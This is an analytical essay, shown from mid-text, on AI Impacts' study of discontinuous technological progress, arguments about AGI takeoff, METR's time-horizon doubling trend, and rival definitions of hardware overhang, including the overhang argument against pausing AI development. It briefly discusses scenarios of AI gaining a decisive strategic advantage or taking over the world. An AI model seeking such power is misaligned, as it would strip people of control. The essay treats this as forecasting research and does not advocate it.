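Four of the ten discontinuities concern the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, so the set is less varied than it looks. The result for nuclear weapons depends on the measure, since they were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight but not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

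The investigation found no ten-year discontinuity in either of its two AI trends. Ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a jump that large. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was also not a jump of that size, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. AlexNet shows that a development can be very important without being far ahead of its trend. Two trends are too few to establish that AI progress is generally smooth.

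The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend, as the *Great Eastern* shows. There was no long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts used the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. Against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical at a particular date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, and the many discontinuities among the warships themselves disappeared. So the *Great Eastern*, though on the list of ten, barely counts as a moderate discontinuity if the trend was already accelerating. Forecasters face the same choice with AI, where a sharp rise might break an exponential trend or continue an accelerating one.

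Whether such jumps are rare depends on how they are measured. AI Impacts found an average of one large robust discontinuity per thousand years of each trend, but these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 1.4% of new data points produced one. If discontinuities depend more on the amount of progress than on the passage of time, a field that advances as fast as AI should have more of them than the yearly rate suggests. All of these figures are best read as upper limits for technology in general because of how the trends were selected.

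### Whether AGI will arrive with a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers eleven arguments for a discontinuity, most of which seemed weak to its researchers. It concludes that no argument they have seen gives convincing reason to expect a large discontinuity "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies", but calls this an open question because many thinkers on the topic disagree.

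One argument from evolution is that humans are far more successful than other apes despite a short evolutionary separation, so intelligence may produce sudden returns near the human level. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as science, and that much of human success may come from language and shared knowledge rather than individual brainpower. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would bring a leap. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing discontinuities.

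A subtler argument for discontinuity is that gradual progress can cross a threshold where value suddenly rises. Boats may improve gradually, for example, but become much more valuable once they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would jump only slightly. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they brought a sudden jump in energy per unit of weight but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The reply works only if developers see the threshold coming and can reach it early by spending more. It wouldn't apply if the resources were already in place and only the right software was missing, as in a hardware overhang.

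AI Impacts treats the intelligence explosion separately. It "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though to humans the effect could be much the same. AI Impacts' researchers were unconvinced that an explosion would happen, since positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. They said quantitative models that implied very fast growth could change their minds, as could strong evidence of an unusually fast and persistent loop. METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is evidence of this kind, but it covers too short a period to show that the loop will persist.

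The conclusion also relies on outdated figures. AI Impacts published the page in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, a month after the updated account of the 38 trends, but the text still gives "around five" verified discontinuities of more than ten years as the basis for its low base rate. The finished investigation found ten events, counting only those with large, robust discontinuities. The later figures don't support a phrase as strong as "extremely low", though they don't refute the conclusion, since the trends were chosen for their jumps.

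### Calendar time and trend time

"Fast takeoff" and "discontinuity" are different ideas, though people often use them interchangeably. Takeoff speed depends on how much calendar time passes, whereas the size of a discontinuity depends on how far progress departs from its earlier trend. On a measure that grows by 0.1% a year, a sudden improvement of 11% is a large discontinuity, though few people might notice it. On a steep enough trend, AI could go from human level to superintelligence in months without a discontinuity.

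*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's capability report for November 2026, estimates that the time horizon of AI systems doubles about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. At this rate, a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, takes 12 months, so a system that suddenly reached ten times the previous horizon would be a discontinuity of only one year. To count as a moderate discontinuity, it would have to multiply the horizon by about ten billion. Starting from 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reports for a public model, the new horizon would be about thirty million years of nonstop human work.

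This calculation doesn't depend much on the details of METR's analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A tenfold jump would still equal 11 to 13 months of progress at the trend rate. The horizons themselves are less certain. One possible bias is that METR used stronger human testers on harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

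Critics can object that a measure which treats a tenfold leap as negligible misses the kind of change people worry about. Land speed records support this objection. AI Impacts reports that the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled car, yet no record was ten years ahead of a linear trend through the whole series. Four moderate discontinuities appear only if the series is split into several trends. An intelligence explosion, which GovAI describes as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, could also fail to register. Even if ten years of progress arrived in a single step after six months, the discontinuity would be 9.5 years, just below the threshold for moderate.

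The measure can be defended because AI Impacts designed it to find breaks in trend, which many arguments about AGI predict. AI Impacts wanted a base rate from other technologies, and measuring jumps in years of progress allows a comparison between ships and superconductors that no physical unit would. The number of years is also the amount of warning that people lose. Someone who extrapolates METR's trend can see a tenfold increase coming a year ahead, but would not have that year of warning if the increase came as a sudden jump.

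This supports measuring discontinuities in years more than it supports the thresholds for grading them. Losing a year of warning matters little for bridges but a great deal if AI may automate its own research next year, yet both losses fall below a ten-year threshold. AI Impacts suggests that a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage. On METR's trend, however, systems only a year ahead of their rivals could have ten times the time horizon. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace accepted that AI could take over the world "without a step change in anything", though she thought it less likely.

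## Hardware overhang

AI Impacts has defined hardware overhang in two ways. In its 2015 glossary, it uses the term for cases in which "large amounts of hardware being used for other purposes become available for AI", and adds that people usually expect this to happen when AI reaches human-level capabilities. On a separate page in 2018, it defined the term as the case in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" when developers finish the software.

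The 2015 definition describes computers switching from other uses to running AI. The 2018 definition requires the hardware to exist before the software does. AI Impacts still had other uses in mind, since it wrote of hardware that "can be diverted", but idle chips would also qualify. The 2018 definition also requires enough hardware for "many" systems. If one human-level system needed most of the world's computers, switching those computers to AI would meet the 2015 definition but not the 2018 one, because they could run only a single system.

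### Copies on the first day

Developers can copy software at almost no cost, so once they have one powerful AI system, the number they can run depends on hardware:

*N* = *H* / *h*,

where *H* is the hardware available, *h* is the hardware each system needs, and *N* is the number of copies that can run at once. To take invented round numbers, suppose 10 million chips are available and a system needs 1,000 of them. Ten thousand copies could run on the first day. AI Impacts thought this might amplify the impact of human-level AI, because the world would go from no such systems to a large number almost immediately.

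In the opposite case, the software arrives before the hardware to run it is cheap. If each system needed 5 million of those 10 million chips, only two copies could run, and AI Impacts expected powerful AI to stay rare in that situation. But if every year the available hardware doubled and better software halved the amount each system needed, the two copies could become about 2,000 in five years.

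BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* argues that how much the world changes depends largely on how many copies of an AGI can run. A hundred million AGIs, each doing as much work as a typical US employee, would add the equivalent of about three-quarters of the country's full-time workforce, which was 135 million in 2024. (The paper likens this to doubling the workforce.) If only a few copies could run, it says, the world just after AGI "would be virtually unchanged". That seems too strong, because a few copies working on AI research might find ways to run many more.

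The formula is hard to use mainly because *h* is uncertain even for existing systems. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and computing, estimates that companies like OpenAI have the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

### Rival meanings

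Other writers use "hardware overhang", "compute overhang" and "computing overhang" for at least three other situations.

| Meaning | What is in surplus | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary entry, 2015 | Hardware in other uses | Usually, AI reaching human level |
| Separate page, 2018 | Hardware that could run many copies | The arrival of the software |
| Computing overhang | Computing power that current algorithms use inefficiently | A much better algorithm |
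| Room for larger training runs | Computing power beyond what the largest training runs use | A developer's decision to train a bigger model |
| Build-up during a pause | Hardware improvements that AI developers have not yet exploited | The end of the pause |

On LessWrong, "computing overhang" has meant a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Parallel defines overhang similarly, as a situation where a goal turns out to need far fewer resources than the best available at the time. Its example, which it calls ambiguous, is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo needed a lot of computing power to play at a human level, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero then played much better on the same hardware or less. A better algorithm lowers *h* in the formula, so a computing overhang can produce a hardware overhang in AI Impacts'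 sense. Developers could also use the gain to run one much more capable system instead of many copies.

The meaning based on training runs comes from the LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”*, which points out that the term has no consensus definition. When the post's author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they most often answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware. The post suggests that if people want a standard definition, a compute overhang should exist "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". However, it mainly advises avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

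AI Impacts' 2018 definition mostly avoids this criticism because it compares the hardware with the software that is eventually developed, rather than with the best software imaginable. As a result, nobody can be sure there is an overhang until the software exists.

Several readers defended the concept in replies to *Taboo “compute overhang”*. One wanted a term for the possibility that a few easy insights would let someone build AGI with much less computing power than the largest training runs so far. In another reply, a reader objected that the proposed standard definition had little to do with takeoff speed, which Bostrom had used the term to discuss, and suggested separating overhang before AGI from overhang after it. The first concerns whether a sufficient algorithm could arrive while there is still room to scale up training, and the second concerns how much more intelligence the system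 could get from the same hardware by improving its own algorithms.

Another reader listed seven things they used the term for, including the chance that researchers far from the largest computers will make a breakthrough and the chance that controls on computing power will work. These are all reasonable questions, but a term with so many uses needs a definition each time.

### The argument against a pause

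The build-up meaning matters most directly for policy because it supports an argument against pausing AI development. Heninger (2023) describes the concern in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a study for AI Impacts. If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely, hardware would have kept improving in the meantime, so developers could immediately train systems with far more computing power than before. Capabilities might then rise rapidly until they returned to the old trend. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to them, than if progress had been steady.

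Some people have gone further and argued for developing AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems always need a large share of the world's hardware and no single breakthrough could suddenly allow thousands of them to run. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* replies to this argument. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence.

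One reply is that even an AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power might be smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. A thousand smarter-than-human AIs could soon follow. AI has plenty of room to become more efficient, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb.

Another reply is that training an AI may take more hardware than running it, and that hardware becomes available as soon as training ends. For instance, if a company trained a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needed 100 to run, it could start 1,000 copies at once (these numbers are also invented). This is a serious problem for the case for speed, because a company could use every chip it had for training and still end up with a hardware overhang in AI Impacts' 2018 sense.

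Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that building ever smarter AIs quickly would teach people how to make them safe. They note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That casts doubt on Altman's reasons more than on the argument. Still, fast software progress keeps the surplus small only if the supply of hardware does not grow just as quickly.

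None of these replies shows that a pause would avoid an overhang. They show that racing ahead may not avoid one either.

### The search for overhangs in other technologies

Heninger found no precedents for hardware overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from AI Impacts' study of discontinuities and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. He was looking for cases where a technology stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while an important input kept improving, and where the technology then caught up quickly.

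The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Progress resumed in earnest in 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record, and was very rapid for two years. Speeds still did not quite return to the earlier trend before progress paused again. Few people were putting much money into record-breaking cars. If the technology had been more valuable, builders might have adopted jet engines sooner and progress might have been smoother.

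Progress in optical cables paused and then recovered rapidly, which looked even more like an overhang, but the cause was internal to the technology. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three simultaneous design changes, whereas most earlier transitions had required one. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

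Prohibition in the United States (1920–1933) was a better parallel to a temporary ban on AI. Heninger could not find data on the cost of producing alcohol, so he looked at consumption, which was lower after Prohibition than before. This is weak evidence about costs, since the Great Depression could also have reduced drinking.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the study suggested the treaties that limited navies between the world wars as another case. Heninger found figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. He concluded that the data were unreliable, with errors as large as a factor of ten, and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The commenter then pointed to aircraft carriers. Aircraft had continued to improve while shipbuilding was slow, and by the commenter's weighted count the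 American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Another commenter replied that the United States was building carriers because it was at war. The effects of the war and of the end of the treaties are hard to separate.

Heninger suggests several reasons overhangs are uncommon. Governments rarely lift bans completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and the rules that replaced the ban left the field more restricted than before the ban. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled workers, who may be slow to return. And if the paused technology accounts for much of the demand for its input, the input may improve more slowly too.

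He concludes that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation. The evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs make it look, because few technologies have gone through a pause of the right kind. The study provides stronger evidence that governments rarely impose and then fully lift such bans than it does about the effects of doing so.

A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that AI may differ from most technologies. Many technologies advance only through research on them, which means little builds up during a pause. AI's bottleneck might instead be computing power, which would "keep getting cheaper" even if developers paused.

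The size of this effect depends on the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. After five years at that rate, the same budget would buy 3.7 times as much computing power. This is slightly less than OpenAI's typical annual growth up to 2025, which was about fourfold. But Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 243. Production probably would not grow so fast without demand for new frontier models, but it might not collapse either, since a ban on more capable AI would still allow people to use existing systems, which also need chips.

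### The 2015 wording in 2026

The glossary's phrase "being used for other purposes" suits a world in which AI takes over hardware that had other uses, but in 2026 manufacturers make much of the relevant hardware specifically for AI. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

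If "other purposes" means purposes other than AI, the 2015 definition excludes the chips best suited to running a powerful new system. The definition works better if the phrase means any use other than running that system. On that reading, there is plenty of hardware to divert. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommender systems, such as the one behind Instagram's feed, or AI from smaller developers.

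The phrase "become available" is also a problem, because few chips are idle. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An overhang is still possible during a shortage, because a company with a much better system could immediately switch its own chips to it and outbid other users for more. Anthropic has already agreed to rent from its rival xAI a whole data center with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

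The available hardware also depends on who develops the software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A Chinese company that built the first powerful system might therefore have access to far fewer chips than an American company would.

The 2018 definition fits these conditions better because it does not depend on how the chips were previously used. It also concerns the capacity to run AI systems, which has grown faster than raw computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If that pace continued and each system's needs stayed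 the same, a two-year software delay would multiply the number of copies that could run on the first day by about 21.

There may already be enough hardware to run "many" powerful AI systems, even if the first one needs a great deal of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. At that upper estimate, the same hardware could run nearly 200,000 copies of a system that needed 10,000 times as much hardware as one of those agents.

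Room for larger training runs may shrink over the same period. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and expand a third faster than the total each year. Within five years they would use about 80% of it, leaving them little spare capacity to take over for a sudden increase in training. The same chips could run an enormous number of copies of a model once its training was over, so the overhang for training could almost disappear while the overhang for running models grew.
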